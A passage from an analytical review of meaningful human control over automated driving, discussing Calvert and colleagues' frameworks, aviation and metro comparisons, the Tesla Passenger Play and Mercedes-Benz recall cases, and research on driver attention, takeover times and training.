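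The framework also helps identify who could have prevented it. The site manager, who knows where the old white lines are still visible, doesn't know that some cars follow them. The software engineer knows they do, but doesn't know about the site. The road authority could require crews to remove or cover old lines, and the manufacturer could exclude roadworks from the operational design domain. Until one of them acts, the driver has to notice the problem herself in the last few seconds.

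Such mismatches can also appear in a system that has been working. Calvert and colleagues report from experience with automated mining vehicles and buses that it is difficult to coordinate software updates between vehicles and the surrounding infrastructure. If the traffic management centre changed the format of its messages, a car that read them correctly last month might no longer register the closure.

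### Aircraft, ships and metros

The case for considering people, vehicles and infrastructure together rests largely on industries that automated earlier than road transport. Aircraft manufacturers introduced automation gradually and worked with the people who would use it. Airlines train their crews systematically and report incidents, with support from regulators and control centres. Calvert and colleagues give an accident rate of 1.08 per million flights. They also say the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, recorded no jet or turboprop aircraft destroyed in 2012 or 2017.

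In studies from 2013 and 2014, unmanned aircraft had about 100 times the accident rate of piloted general aircraft. Calvert and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor controls and displays. The comparison is too rough to show how much control design contributed, because operators can accept more risk with an aircraft that has nobody in it.

Good practice did not prevent two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. The MAX was a new version of a familiar aircraft, with larger engines. According to testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee, the engines and their housings tended to push the nose up in some conditions, so Boeing changed the aerodynamics and added software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down. Fortune (2020) reported that Boeing intended MCAS to make the MAX feel the same to pilots as the previous model. In both crashes, a single faulty sensor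 triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down repeatedly.

The pilots had little chance of understanding what was happening. Calvert and colleagues, citing Endsley's *Human Factors & Aviation Safety* (2019), write that the pilots did not know the system was installed. Federal guidelines were based on the assumption that a pilot would respond to such a fault within four seconds, according to a summary by ASIS International, an association of security professionals. During development in 2012, a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds.

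The regulator also knew too little about MCAS. Jacobsen (2024), a former engineer at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told the Senate that he learned why only from a congressional report. Boeing staff had recorded at a June 2013 meeting that emphasising MCAS as a new function might increase the "certification and training impact". He believed experienced FAA engineers would have rejected the original design immediately if they had known about it.

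CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes* reports that the FAA had nevertheless found the aircraft compliant with its standards, although congressional investigators called it "demonstratively unsafe". The House Transportation Committee blamed the crashes on engineers' faulty assumptions, managers' lack of transparency and grossly insufficient FAA oversight in *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020). A review that looked only at the pilots, the software or the rules would have missed much of this.

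The MAX therefore supports considering people and machines together. Boeing altered an aircraft that pilots already knew and tried to make the change unnoticeable. A driver whose car receives new software overnight may be in a similar position to those pilots. But the crashes do little to support the infrastructure row, because none of these explanations depends on airports or air traffic control.

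Shipping provides evidence about operators who have little to do until something goes wrong. Many ships use dynamic positioning, in which a computer holds the vessel in place. Operators described this work to researchers as "99% boredom and 1% panic". When the ship drifted out of position, many alarms sounded together, and the crew couldn't understand the situation at a glance from the displays. Calvert and colleagues link the resulting accidents to poor alarms, poor training and poor understanding of the whole system, and treat these as failures of tracing.

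Removing the crew from a ship changes the risks. In 2017, Krzysztof Wróbel and colleagues reviewed 100 shipping accidents and asked what would have happened if the ships had been autonomous. They thought groundings would have been less likely, but that groundings and fires would have had worse consequences with nobody on board to deal with them. Unmanned survey vessels have worked well, mostly in places with little traffic, where success doesn't depend on quick human intervention.

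Driverless metros have the best record of the three. By 2018, 64 fully automated metros were running on 1,026 kilometres of line in 42 cities. Copenhagen's opened in 2002 and has run around the clock since 2009. Barriers keep other traffic and people off the tracks, many platforms have a second set of doors, and staff in central control rooms watch the trains continuously. Calvert and colleagues knew of no major accident caused primarily by an automation failure, but they note that systematic data on minor incidents are scarce.

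### What carries over to a shared road

Metros are the best evidence for the infrastructure row, but they are safe largely because their builders removed the situations that make driving hard, such as having to predict whether a cyclist is about to turn. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci describe the nearest equivalent on a road, a self-driving car in a dedicated lane with signs it can read and fairly predictable encounters. They think such a car could remain under meaningful human control without anyone supervising it. A city could build lanes like this for buses or airport shuttles, but hardly on every street.

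Remote supervision is also harder on a road than on a metro, although the remote supervisor has the same place in the framework as a metro controller. If something goes wrong on a metro, control room staff can usually stop the train and keep others out of that section of track. A car that stops in a live motorway lane obstructs the traffic behind it. Remote staff therefore have fewer safe choices, and they may have to solve the problem faster and with a worse view of it.

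Aviation's reliance on trained crews carries over to cars even less well. Most car owners receive no training in their vehicle's automation, and a driver on a busy road may have only a few seconds to act. For car designers, the MAX is more useful as a warning than as a model. One test pilot's slow response should make them doubt any plan that needs an untrained owner to diagnose a software fault in four seconds, although it does not establish how fast pilots usually react.

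The road figures in the 2024 chapter date from 2017 or earlier. Waymo's human drivers took over about once every 5,000 miles in 2016, while Uber's took over about once a mile in March 2017. But a person who has had nothing to do for 5,000 miles is poorly prepared for the next emergency. Google's cars had three police-reportable crashes in about 2.2 million kilometres up to the end of 2015, or 1.36 per million. Calvert and colleagues compare this with a rate about three times as high for human drivers in the same area. Three crashes are too few to give a precise rate, however. The usual 95% range runs from about 0.3 to 4 per million kilometres, and its upper end nearly reaches the human figure.

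The practices that transfer best need neither a fenced track nor a professional crew. A carmaker can report all its incidents, tell drivers about every new function that can steer or brake, and test whether its warnings make sense to someone who has stopped paying attention. It can also introduce automation in small steps, and road authorities can keep automation off roads that are too complicated for it.

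Even so, these comparisons do not test the framework itself. The cases were chosen and the lessons drawn afterwards, and nobody has compared similar transport systems designed with and without the framework. The paper argues that the framework answers the lessons because it includes the operational design domain, a safety buffer and a traffic management centre as backup. Including them should remind designers to consider them, but it doesn't show that a particular buffer is large enough or that the centre will respond in time.

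### Calvert's 2025 generalisation

In 2025, Calvert extended the scheme to autonomous systems in general. He broke down existing accounts of control in defence, transport and healthcare into their main elements. He did the same with related ideas, such as certifying autonomous systems and their operators, or designing AI so that people can contest its decisions. He then grouped these elements into nine principles for putting meaningful human control into practice.

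Five were already part of the Delft work: tracking, tracing, the distinction between distal and proximal, the view of the system as a whole, and the updating of systems and users over time. The other four are more practical:

- Use meaningful human control both to design a system and to evaluate it once it is running.
- Involve a broad range of affected and knowledgeable people in design and evaluation.
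- State clearly how the human and the machine divide or share control.
- Build in redundancy, so that one failure does not become a catastrophe.

The main addition is redundancy, which Calvert found the theory of meaningful human control did not yet include. The tracking condition doesn't specify what should happen when a part breaks that the system needs in order to respond. The original MCAS acted on one sensor, so it could not check a false reading against a second one. Calvert argues that designers should choose the amount of redundancy by weighing it against the consequences of losing control.

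His method shows where the existing accounts agree, which makes the list a reasonable starting point. But the accounts he combined could share the same mistakes, so their agreement doesn't show that following all nine principles makes a system safer.

Calvert's generic framework replaces the three rows with three layers around the technology. The innermost layer contains the autonomous technology, its user, and a remote controller or supervisor if there is one. The next contains the designers and manufacturers, the training of users, and the environment in which the system operates. Government, regulators and society form the outermost layer. They mostly act through the people and organisations in the inner two layers, although public pressure can also affect manufacturers and users directly.

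This arrangement suits a surgical robot or a drone as well as a car, but it no longer gives infrastructure its own row, which is a loss for road traffic. Calvert describes the physical surroundings as generally static constraints on where a machine can go, yet on a motorway the road authority can change the speed limit by the minute and close a lane at night. Calvert does allow for public authorities managing the environment in some systems, and he expects each field to refine the framework for itself. A road authority refining it would do well to restore the infrastructure row.

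Research on cars has so far concentrated on the innermost layer. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) acknowledges that government, regulators, manufacturers and the driver may share control, but its experiment studies drivers overtaking on a two-lane road in a simulator. Drivers are much easier to study experimentally than regulators.

### How much the order matters

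Calvert puts the remote supervisor on the boundary between proximal and distal. She may be many kilometres from the vehicle and responsible for several others, but he includes her in the innermost layer because she can directly influence what the vehicle does next. The earlier framework puts the traffic management centre at the distal end of the infrastructure row, even though the centre's decisions can have a similarly immediate effect. In one of the framework's examples, double-parked cars block an automated vehicle, which will not cross a solid line unless the centre gives permission.

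Calvert and colleagues admit that the placement of some components is open to discussion, but say that a component's exact location is not critical to its role or to achieving meaningful human control, and that the categories give the framework structure. This is in some tension with Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's original scale, on which only relative position matters.

The doubtful placements include that of the driving software, the most important component in the vehicle. Calvert and colleagues put it at the distal end of its row because its designers program almost all of it in advance, but in their second diagram, which shows how control changes over time, they call it a proximal agent alongside the driver. They also describe the physical state of the road as distal and road markings as proximal, so it is unclear where a worn marking belongs.

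Much of the confusion comes from using one scale for both when somebody set a reason and when a component acts on it. An engineer may choose a following distance years before a trip, and the software may apply it a tenth of a second before the car brakes. The engineer's decision is distal, and the software's action is proximal. If the framework recorded both, the driving software would no longer need to appear in two places.

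The authors' reply is good enough for listing who and what influences a vehicle. The roadworks example would expose the same mismatch between the white lines and the software wherever one placed the traffic management centre in the order. The order matters more if a designer uses it to settle conflicts, as in Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's algorithm, which gives priority to more distal reasons. Whether a remote worker's instruction to cross a solid line takes priority might then depend on which version of the framework the designer used.

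It also affects what an employer should expect of remote staff. If a company treats its supervisor as a distal overseer, she may only need to understand the system and review its behaviour regularly. If it relies on her to get a vehicle out of danger, she needs a clear view of the road, a fast connection and few enough vehicles to watch that she can respond in time.

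## Operational process design and the feedback that changes vehicle and driver

The integrated system proximity framework lists who and what influences a vehicle, but it cannot represent changes over time, such as a driver growing careless or the manufacturer replacing the software. The second diagram, operational process design, covers such changes. Calvert and colleagues argue that people will gain more meaningful human control only if they can change the processes and institutions around a vehicle. Most of the diagram therefore consists of arrows, which represent information flowing from the vehicle and changes flowing back to it.

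### Once round the loop

An automated vehicle is at the centre, with two possible operators, the driving software and the driver. The surrounding elements are the traffic, the road infrastructure, the vehicle's designers, government and its regulators, and society. "Designers" means everyone who helps to design any part of the vehicle, so a carmaker and its camera supplier share one box.

Suppose a car with its automation on is following a lorry on a motorway. The lorry brakes hard, and the car stops a metre short of it. In the diagram, this is an interaction with traffic, which people can judge desirable or undesirable. Nobody would call this one desirable, but what changes as a result depends on who finds out about it.

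The driver already knows, and she may keep a longer distance from now on or watch lorries more closely. Software that learns from experience might adjust as well. The manufacturer may find out from the car's data, and its engineers can then lengthen the following distance in every car of that model. The left side of Calvert and colleagues' diagram shows this direct route from traffic to designers.

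The route on the right is longer. If the car had hit the lorry, newspapers might have reported the crash, readers might have demanded action, and a regulator might have investigated and pressed the manufacturer for a change. Regulators can also act on the road itself or on drivers, for example by requiring training.

Either way, the altered car returns to traffic and the loop starts again. The longer following distance makes another near-collision with a lorry less likely, but it also leaves a gap that other drivers can cut into, so the engineers soon have a different kind of event to judge.

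Calvert kept this loop in his 2025 generalisation. He added that society often needs a trigger before it applies pressure, and that the trigger is often something the system did in operation.

The longer route was in use in September 2026. Popa (2026) reports in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* that NBC News had found 43 videos of Tesla owners asleep or otherwise distracted at the wheel. Congressman Raja Krishnamoorthi then asked the US transportation secretary what regulators intended to do about drivers who sleep while using Full Self-Driving (Supervised), Tesla's more capable Level 2 system. He also asked whether the camera that watches the driver still works if the driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens.

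One owner told NBC that he naps with Full Self-Driving switched on, and that "the taboo has fallen away" as the software improved. He is learning from experience, as drivers are assumed to in the diagram, but he is wrongly learning that napping is acceptable. If people judge an interaction by its outcome, they will count every nap that ends safely as a good interaction, and the feedback will encourage more napping.

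### Four kinds of updating

Calvert and colleagues classify changes by where they come from and whether anyone intends them. A proximal update arises within the vehicle and driver during operation, while a distal one comes from outside. An explicit update is one that somebody makes on purpose, and an implicit update happens without anyone setting out to improve control. This gives four combinations. The authors discuss them only as ways of increasing control, but each can also reduce it:

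| Kind of updating | A change that strengthens control | A change that weakens control |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit proximal | A near-collision teaches a driver to keep her distance | Months of safe trips teach her that she needn't watch the road |
| Explicit distal | A manufacturer sends out software that works better in rain | A manufacturer decides to let supervising drivers text |
| Explicit proximal | A driver switches on a speed limiter | A driver hides from the monitoring camera |
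| Implicit distal | A council repaints a road for human drivers, and cameras happen to read the new lines better | A manufacturer adds entertainment for passengers, and it happens to distract drivers |

Explicit distal updating can also change the driver. When the Dutch vehicle authority, the RDW, approved Full Self-Driving (Supervised) in April 2026, drivers in the Netherlands had to pass a tutorial and a quiz before switching it on, according to Popa. Calvert and colleagues had suggested a very similar short course and mock exam for new owners.

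The boundaries between the categories are loose. Calvert lists a person's training as an example of proximal updating in his principles, but treats user training as explicit distal updating in his framework. The second classification fits the definitions better when a regulator or manufacturer provides the training, because the change is then external and intentional.

The diagram uses only implicit proximal and explicit distal updating. Calvert and colleagues leave out explicit proximal updating because, in their view, it just describes the normal operation of a car, such as a driver's short-term intervention of setting a speed limiter. They leave out implicit distal updating because designers and regulators cannot bring it about deliberately. They conclude that vehicle designers cannot rely on either of the omitted kinds.

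A plan to improve control can reasonably leave both out, because manufacturers cannot plan unintended improvements. But a plan to keep the control people already have should consider them, because designers can still look for unintended changes. For example, a designer could compare how often cars lose track of their lane on a stretch of road before and after a council resurfaces it. If the rate rises, she can restrict the automation there or ask the council to repaint the lines.

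Explicit proximal changes also deserve more attention. Popa reports that some Tesla owners defeat the monitoring camera with sunglasses, doll heads, or photographs of themselves propped in front of the lens. These owners are deliberately changing how the car responds to them. It's hard to call this normal operation, and a photograph can stay in front of a camera much longer than a speed limiter stays on.

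The wording of the definitions makes these omissions easier to miss. Calvert and colleagues define explicit distal updating as an *improvement* in meaningful human control through outside influence, and implicit proximal updating as the ability to *increase* it through learning. Under a strict reading, a software update that makes control worse does not count as updating. The table above does not assume that updates improve control, because people usually discover only afterwards whether a change helped.

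### The safety buffer

Designers cannot anticipate every human reason that might matter on a road, and software will follow imperfectly the ones they do program. Calvert and colleagues express what designers should aim for in one line:

Reasons(ADCS) → Reasons(Human) + *b*

ADCS (automated driving control system) is their name for the software that drives the car. The arrow means that the reasons built into this software should match human reasons as closely as possible, which in their account come from society and government through public pressure, policy or law. The letter *b* is the buffer, a safety margin for any remaining mismatch.

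The paper presents this as an equation, but nobody can calculate with it because reasons have no unit of measurement. An engineer cannot subtract the software's reasons from a pedestrian's to find how large *b* has to be. The equation states a design aim, and is still useful as a reminder that designers should expect their software to get some human reasons wrong and allow for those errors.

A particular buffer can be measured, though. One of the chapter's two examples is extra time for handing control back to a driver. At 100 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 28 metres a second, so ten extra seconds take up about 280 metres of road. If the designers already expect drivers to need ten seconds, the car has to ask for help 20 seconds, or about 560 metres, before the point where its automation stops working.

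The distance needed may be farther than the car can see. If its cameras recognise roadworks only at 200 metres, the driver gets just over seven seconds, less than the ten she is expected to need, leaving no buffer. She would get 20 seconds from 200 metres only if the car were already travelling at 36 kilometres an hour, which would be dangerous on a motorway. The designers could instead have the car rely on a message from a traffic management centre, but then the buffer would depend on a road authority sending accurate messages.

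A buffer can also shrink without any change to the software. A driver who hasn't had to take over for months might need 15 seconds instead of ten, which would use up half of the extra ten seconds. The manufacturer would notice only if it measured how long its customers actually take, and the diagram doesn't require that.

The chapter's other example of a buffer is a request for confirmation, which prompts the driver or passenger to approve an action before it happens. This takes up less road space, but it works only if people read the prompt and answer it honestly. Tesla relied on such a prompt when it let people play video games in moving cars.

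### Entertainment in moving cars, and two routes to removing it

From June 2019, people could play games on a Tesla's central touchscreen while the car was in Park. On 24 December 2020, Tesla sent out a software update that added Passenger Play, which let people play some of the games while the car was moving. *Tesla Passenger Play* (2023), the closing report of an investigation by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts the number of cars involved at 580,121. Tesla chose mostly turn-based games and shrank the picture to leave room for the driving display. Players had to press a button affirming they were passengers, but a driver could press it too.

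On 6 November 2021, the owner of a Model 3 complained to NHTSA. The press took up the story in early December, and *Gaming while driving* (Krisher, 2021) reported that the agency was in touch with Tesla about it. NHTSA opened its investigation on 21 December. Its opening notice, *Tesla "Passenger Play"* (2021), recorded that single complaint and no crashes. Tesla then switched Passenger Play off at NHTSA's request. The closing report dates this to December 2022, evidently a slip for 2021, since the software's version number begins with 2021 and Fox Business's *Investigation into Tesla's passenger play comes to an end* also places the change in late 2021.

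Mercedes-Benz had a similar problem that autumn. In mid-November 2021, it found that television and some other functions stayed available during driving in one of its own cars in Germany. Mercedes-Benz USA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2021) traces the fault to an incorrect configuration that had been on a company server since the start of the month. The company decided on a recall on 19 November and reported it to NHTSA ten days later. The recall covered 227 cars in the United States, with no known crashes, and Mercedes-Benz fixed the fault on its server.

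Calvert and colleagues use these cases to illustrate the two feedback routes. Mercedes-Benz took the direct route by finding the problem itself and acting on its own initiative. With Tesla, the press reported the games, the public pressured the regulator, and the regulator's investigation led to an update. Both cases ended with an explicit distal update that removed a distraction.

According to NHTSA's documents, a complaint from a Tesla owner near Portland, Oregon, prompted the investigation. The owner filed it about a month before the press coverage, so the feedback from society began with one person, though the coverage may well have sped up the process.

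The diagram also has no category for the change that created the hazard, although it can explain how Tesla removed it. Tesla released Passenger Play to entertain passengers, and if it weakened drivers' supervision, that was a side effect. Calvert and colleagues' example of implicit distal updating is a road change that somebody makes for other reasons and that happens to affect control. Passenger Play fits that description, except that its effect was harmful.

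The companies in the two cases had different intentions, so the cases don't by themselves show that the direct route is better. Mercedes-Benz had always meant to block television in a moving car, so its engineers had no reason to dispute the fault once they saw it. Tesla had decided to allow the games. Direct feedback works well for slips, because the designer already agrees that the result is wrong, but much less well for decisions the designer still defends.

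Tesla did have direct feedback in its own trip logs. In about a third of the trips on which somebody used Passenger Play while the car was moving, the sensor in the front passenger seat detected nobody. NHTSA calls this only "apparent driver use", and seat sensors can make mistakes, but mistakes seem unlikely to explain so many trips. Tesla reported the figure in answer to a letter from NHTSA.

The regulator also had some influence on the direct route, without having to open an investigation. US law requires manufacturers to identify and repair safety defects, and Krisher notes that Mercedes-Benz had agreed in 2019 to pay a $13 million penalty over failures in reporting recalls. He thinks the company was probably paying close attention to the rules as a result.

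Both remedies missed some cars. *Recall Campaign Launch Notification* (Gunther, 2022), a notice to Mercedes-Benz dealers, reports that 35 of the 227 cars still had the wrong settings two months after the company found the fault. Each needed a manual reset, for which the company allowed six minutes of labour. The server had been unable to update these cars, according to the amended recall filing, Mercedes-Benz USA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022). Tesla's update reached a larger share of its cars, 97% within a month, but the remaining 3% amounted to about 17,000 cars.

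Calvert and colleagues add that removing the games does not make supervising less dull. A bored driver with no entertainment from the car will probably find some elsewhere.

### Delay, harmful updates and disputes

The diagram's arrows have no times attached. In the Tesla case, 317 days passed between the release of Passenger Play and the first complaint, and about six weeks between the complaint and the removal. A quicker regulator could therefore have had the games removed at most six weeks sooner, although Calvert and colleagues may be right that regulators have generally reacted more slowly than manufacturers. If Tesla had been required to examine its own logs a month after release, the games might have been removed by February.

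A time limit would matter most when a manufacturer changes a whole fleet at once, because hundreds of thousands of drivers can receive a feature long before anyone has evidence about its effects. Waiting for a trigger is also risky if the trigger is usually an accident. Nobody reported a crash involving Passenger Play, so without one attentive owner the feature could have stayed for years.

The diagram also doesn't include a check on whether an update leaves control at least as good as before; the arrow runs straight from the designers to the vehicle. In December 2025, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was asked whether drivers could text while using the newest version of Full Self-Driving. He replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes." Rogelberg (2025) points out in *Elon Musk says Tesla owners will soon be able to text* that texting at the wheel is illegal in almost every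 American state and that the system still requires the driver to supervise.

Alexandra Mueller, a scientist at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, told Rogelberg that earlier safety assessments would no longer apply to a car used this way, because its maker would have changed how the technology supports the driver. This is a serious problem for anyone who approves a vehicle once and then lets it change. Even if the steering and braking software stayed the same or improved, the old test results would apply only to a driver who was looking at the road.

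A useful check would compare the driver and car together before and after a change, to see whether the car still responds to the same human reasons, whether drivers understand what is new, and whether they can still take over in time. Calvert and colleagues urge governments to consider requiring checks on meaningful human control for any new development, along with an enforceable action plan from each manufacturer, but they don't specify what a car would have to pass. Regulators sometimes review a remedy after its release, as NHTSA did when it opened a query into whether Tesla's Autopilot recall had worked, but by then people are already driving the altered cars.

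The third gap appears when a designer and a regulator disagree. Tesla told NHTSA that Passenger Play created no unreasonable risk. It cited the disclaimer, the smaller picture, and images it considered no more distracting than a navigation map, and said that a year of use had produced no consumer complaints or collisions. NHTSA replied that its guidelines, which are not binding, recommend always locking such content while a car is being driven. It was particularly concerned about the Model 3 and Model Y, which made up 86% of the cars, because they show speed and Autopilot status only on the central screen, where the games also appeared. NHTSA concluded that many drivers will disregard on-screen notices and that manufacturers need technical locks instead. This counts against using a confirmation request as a buffer when the person answering has a reason to say yes.

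Tesla withdrew its video game feature voluntarily, and NHTSA closed the case in May 2023 without seeking a recall, as The Truth About Cars reported in *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla's Video Game Feature*. The agency added that closing the case did not mean it had found no defect, so a manufacturer that wanted to release a similar feature would have learned little about whether it was allowed to. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, had warned Krisher in 2021 that if NHTSA took no action against Tesla, it would have one standard for Tesla and another for everyone else.

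Governments can force designers to change their vehicles, so Calvert and colleagues might answer that the diagram does settle such disputes. But a regulator has to make a case first, and the designer owns much of the evidence. For example, NHTSA received Tesla's usage data in March 2022, after the feature had been removed.

The buffer relation doesn't settle the dispute either. A passenger's wish to pass the time and the public's wish for attentive drivers are both human reasons. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's algorithm would favour the public's reason as the more distal one, but Tesla could have agreed and still argued that the two reasons didn't conflict, because the games were for passengers only. Tesla and the regulator mainly had a factual disagreement about how often drivers would play.

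They could have agreed before release on what evidence would decide it. For example, Tesla could have promised to withdraw Passenger Play if, after one month, the passenger seat was empty on more than one in 20 of the trips on which someone played a game while the car was moving. A result near one in three would have led to its withdrawal by early 2021. Such an agreement needs a manufacturer willing to share its data, and perhaps a regulator willing to publish it. Popa reports that five other EU countries have accepted the Dutch approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised) without running their own tests, and that the assessment behind it is confidential at Tesla's request.

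## How drivers gain or lose control through experience and training

Operational process design assumes that a driver learns as she drives. Calvert and colleagues suggest that even a driver who nearly crashes while playing a video game may understand her role better afterwards. But *Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* (2018) describes a mismatch between the supervisory skill that automation requires and the vehicle-handling skill that drivers mostly have. Whether drivers get better at supervising as they use the car depends on what it lets them practise.

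### What practice improves

Experience helps with the simplest automation. *A practitioner’s View of Driver Training for automated driving From Driving Examiners* (Heikoop, Calvert and colleagues, 2020) cites an experiment by Larsson, Kircher and Hultgren on adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the vehicle ahead. Drivers who were used to it responded faster to a potentially dangerous situation than drivers who were not, but they were no faster when the car also steered. This is probably because a driver using only cruise control still has to steer, so she keeps looking at the road and sees how the system brakes.

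People who use more capable systems also learn where these fail. *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025) analysed interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and of FSD Beta, an early version of Full Self-Driving. One driver had learned to hold the wheel near the bottom so that if it jerked suddenly, a hand would stop it before it turned far. Another had sometimes let go of the wheel in FSD Beta, but had "kind of learned not to do that".

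Taking over from automation is a skill, and reliable automation gives drivers few chances to practise it. When the pandemic stopped a large simulator study at Delft, the lead researchers tested the set-up on themselves, with one participant per study. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report a learning curve for lane keeping over 81 repetitions. One person's results are weak evidence, but an owner whose car requests a takeover once a month would need almost seven years to get that much practice.

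### What weeks of use do to attention

Psychologists have known since Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s that people watching for rare signals miss more of them the longer they watch. Growing trust makes this worse, even though that trust can be reasonable. If a car makes one dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles, at random, and its owner drives 1,000 miles a month with the automation on, she has about a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake in her first month and a 30% chance of seeing none in her first year. A driver who has seen none has reason to think the car is safe, even though a fleet of 100,000 such cars would make about 10,000 dangerous mistakes a month.

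In the field study *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2025) observed 29 people over four weeks with Volvo's Pilot Assist, which combines adaptive cruise control with lane centring. In two of the three groups, drivers were more likely to be busy with something else or have both hands off the wheel in the last two weeks than in the first two. The third group often did this from the start. Reagan and colleagues suggest that these drivers spent more time on roads where the system works well, and so relaxed sooner.

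Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, gave 14 people who had never used partial automation a month with a 2020 Tesla Model 3. When Autopilot classified a driver as inattentive, it issued a series of reminders, and if the driver ignored them, it slowed the car and locked the driver out of the system. The drivers learned to answer the reminders faster, so fewer reminders escalated in the second half of the month, and lockouts (16 in all) became rarer. But the drivers also learned how long they could look away before they had to respond. They spent more time on other activities and looked away from the road more, which set off more first reminders.

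These drivers had fewer lockouts over time but glanced away from the road more often, and the glances matter more than the lockouts when the car makes a mistake without warning. The samples are small, and a month with an unfamiliar car may not predict how an owner behaves in the third year. Still, the AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* also found that drivers paid less attention to the driving task after six to eight weeks with partial automation, at least on simpler roads.

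The field studies therefore give little evidence that use alone makes drivers better at supervising the automation. Drivers do learn, but mostly from the safe trips and reminders they experience every day.

### Fading skill and confusion about modes

Driver assistance takes over steering and braking first, and leaves the driver to assess situations and handle the difficult ones. Heikoop and colleagues brought together eleven Dutch driving examiners, who thought that a car should ideally help with what people find difficult instead, and leave them the easy parts, which maintain their basic skills. Some examiners argued that a driver who loses the basic skills cannot perform complex manoeuvres either, while others thought that the complex skills would survive.

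Heikoop and colleagues found little research on how much manual driving deteriorates. One Tesla driver told interviewers that switching Autopilot off felt like "starting out driving again all over". This feeling is weaker evidence than a measured loss of skill, but it suggests that this driver may drive less well than usual in the first minute after a takeover.

A driver can also lose control because she is wrong about what the car is doing. The examiners all regarded this "automation surprise" as a serious safety problem. Their example was a driver who leaves a busy motorway with adaptive cruise control still on. The car has been crawling behind other traffic, and when it reaches the empty slip road, it accelerates towards the bend. Nothing has broken, but the driver has forgotten the speed she set earlier, and because the system needs no input from her, nothing has reminded her of it. Experience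 helps with a surprise like this one, which drivers meet often and usually survive, but it helps less if the next update changes how the car behaves.

### How long a takeover takes

The best-known figures on how long drivers take to resume control come from *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017). In a simulated automated car, 26 people either read a newspaper or monitored the system, and were asked to resume control when nothing dangerous was happening. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds (University of Southampton, *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety*, 2017). Those who had been reading were slower, and their times varied more. Eriksson and Stanton advised designers to plan for the whole range of drivers instead of the average one.

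Calvert and colleagues quote this range, rounded to two to 26 seconds, in a passage about emergencies, which goes beyond what the study measured. Eriksson and Stanton chose to study unhurried handovers, such as a planned exit from a motorway, and found that people took longer than in earlier experiments with urgent requests. A driver who took 25 seconds may simply have finished reading before taking over.

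*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on takeovers and reports that short deadlines make drivers take over faster, but also lead them to overreact and drive worse afterwards. It cites an analysis of 520 cases in which the average takeover took 2.72 seconds, with the means of individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The usual definition makes takeovers look quicker than they are, because timing ends at the driver's first conscious input, such as turning the wheel by more than two degrees, when the driver may still be working out what is around the vehicle.

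The times are also skewed: most drivers respond fairly quickly, and a minority take much longer. Many experiments allow seven seconds, which covers the average driver comfortably and may fail the slow ones. Liang and colleagues would rather have the car predict how long this driver will need in this situation, and then add a margin:

Time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer

This is the buffer from operational process design, in a form that engineers can calculate. Using experiments that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues calculate an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6.00 seconds. At 100 kilometres an hour, a vehicle travels about 240 metres in the combined time. A longer buffer is not always better, because a driver who sees no reason for a very early takeover request may dismiss it as a false alarm.

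All of this applies to Level 3, where the car requests a takeover, but a Level 2 car may never alert the driver. The Tesla that crashed near Williston did not detect the lorry, so it could not have warned its driver, who had to notice the danger himself. Published takeover times exclude the time needed to notice a danger because researchers measure from the request. They are therefore too optimistic for the driver-assistance systems most people use in the cases that matter most, when the car gives no warning.

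### What Tesla drivers say about supervising

The Tesla interviews give the fullest picture of how owners understand their role. Interviewers spoke by video to 103 people, recruited mainly through online Tesla groups, for an average of 78 minutes. Suryana and colleagues could use 99 of the interviews. To check the tracing condition, they asked whether drivers kept their hands on the wheel, stayed alert, were ready to step in and accepted responsibility.

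| Topic | What drivers said | Drivers who mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Both on the wheel | 39 |
| Hands | One on the wheel | 13 |
| Hands | It depends on the mode | 16 |
| Alertness | It depends on the mode | 26 |
| Readiness to step in | It depends on the mode | 28 |
| Responsibility | The driver keeps it | 19 |

These figures count the people who raised each point, so they do not add up to 99 and are not percentages of all Tesla owners. They probably also overstate how careful drivers are, because few people will tell a researcher on camera that they ignore a safety rule, and because Tesla had admitted drivers to FSD Beta partly based on their safety scores.

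Even so, many drivers admitted to relaxing. One no longer paid full attention on familiar roads, having "gotten comfortable with it over time". Others rested a hand on the wheel because the hand's weight was enough to prevent a warning. Some, however, said they saw more of the traffic because they no longer had to think about staying in lane. Both accounts may be true, since automation frees some attention and drivers decide whether to use it to check the mirrors or look at the scenery.

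Suryana and colleagues conclude that drivers formally met the tracing condition because they knew they had to stay alert, although their behaviour varied. That conclusion is generous, because knowing the rule about keeping hands on the wheel is a small part of understanding what the system can do. A driver can know the rule without knowing that her car might miss a lorry crossing the road.

### What training can and cannot repair

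Driver training is a form of explicit distal updating. *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles* (Shaw, Large and Burnett, 2020) tested whether training works better than a manual. The study began with interviews of ten experienced drivers and driving instructors, who could not name any new skill that automated cars would require and believed that existing skills would probably be enough.

Shaw and colleagues put two groups of experienced drivers in a simulated Level 3 car. One group had read a user manual. The other had taken a narrated course on how automation works, its limits, and a routine called CHAT (check the surroundings, assess the risks, then take over). When the car signaled them to prepare to drive, the trained drivers first looked at the road after 7.3 seconds on average, and the manual readers after 21.

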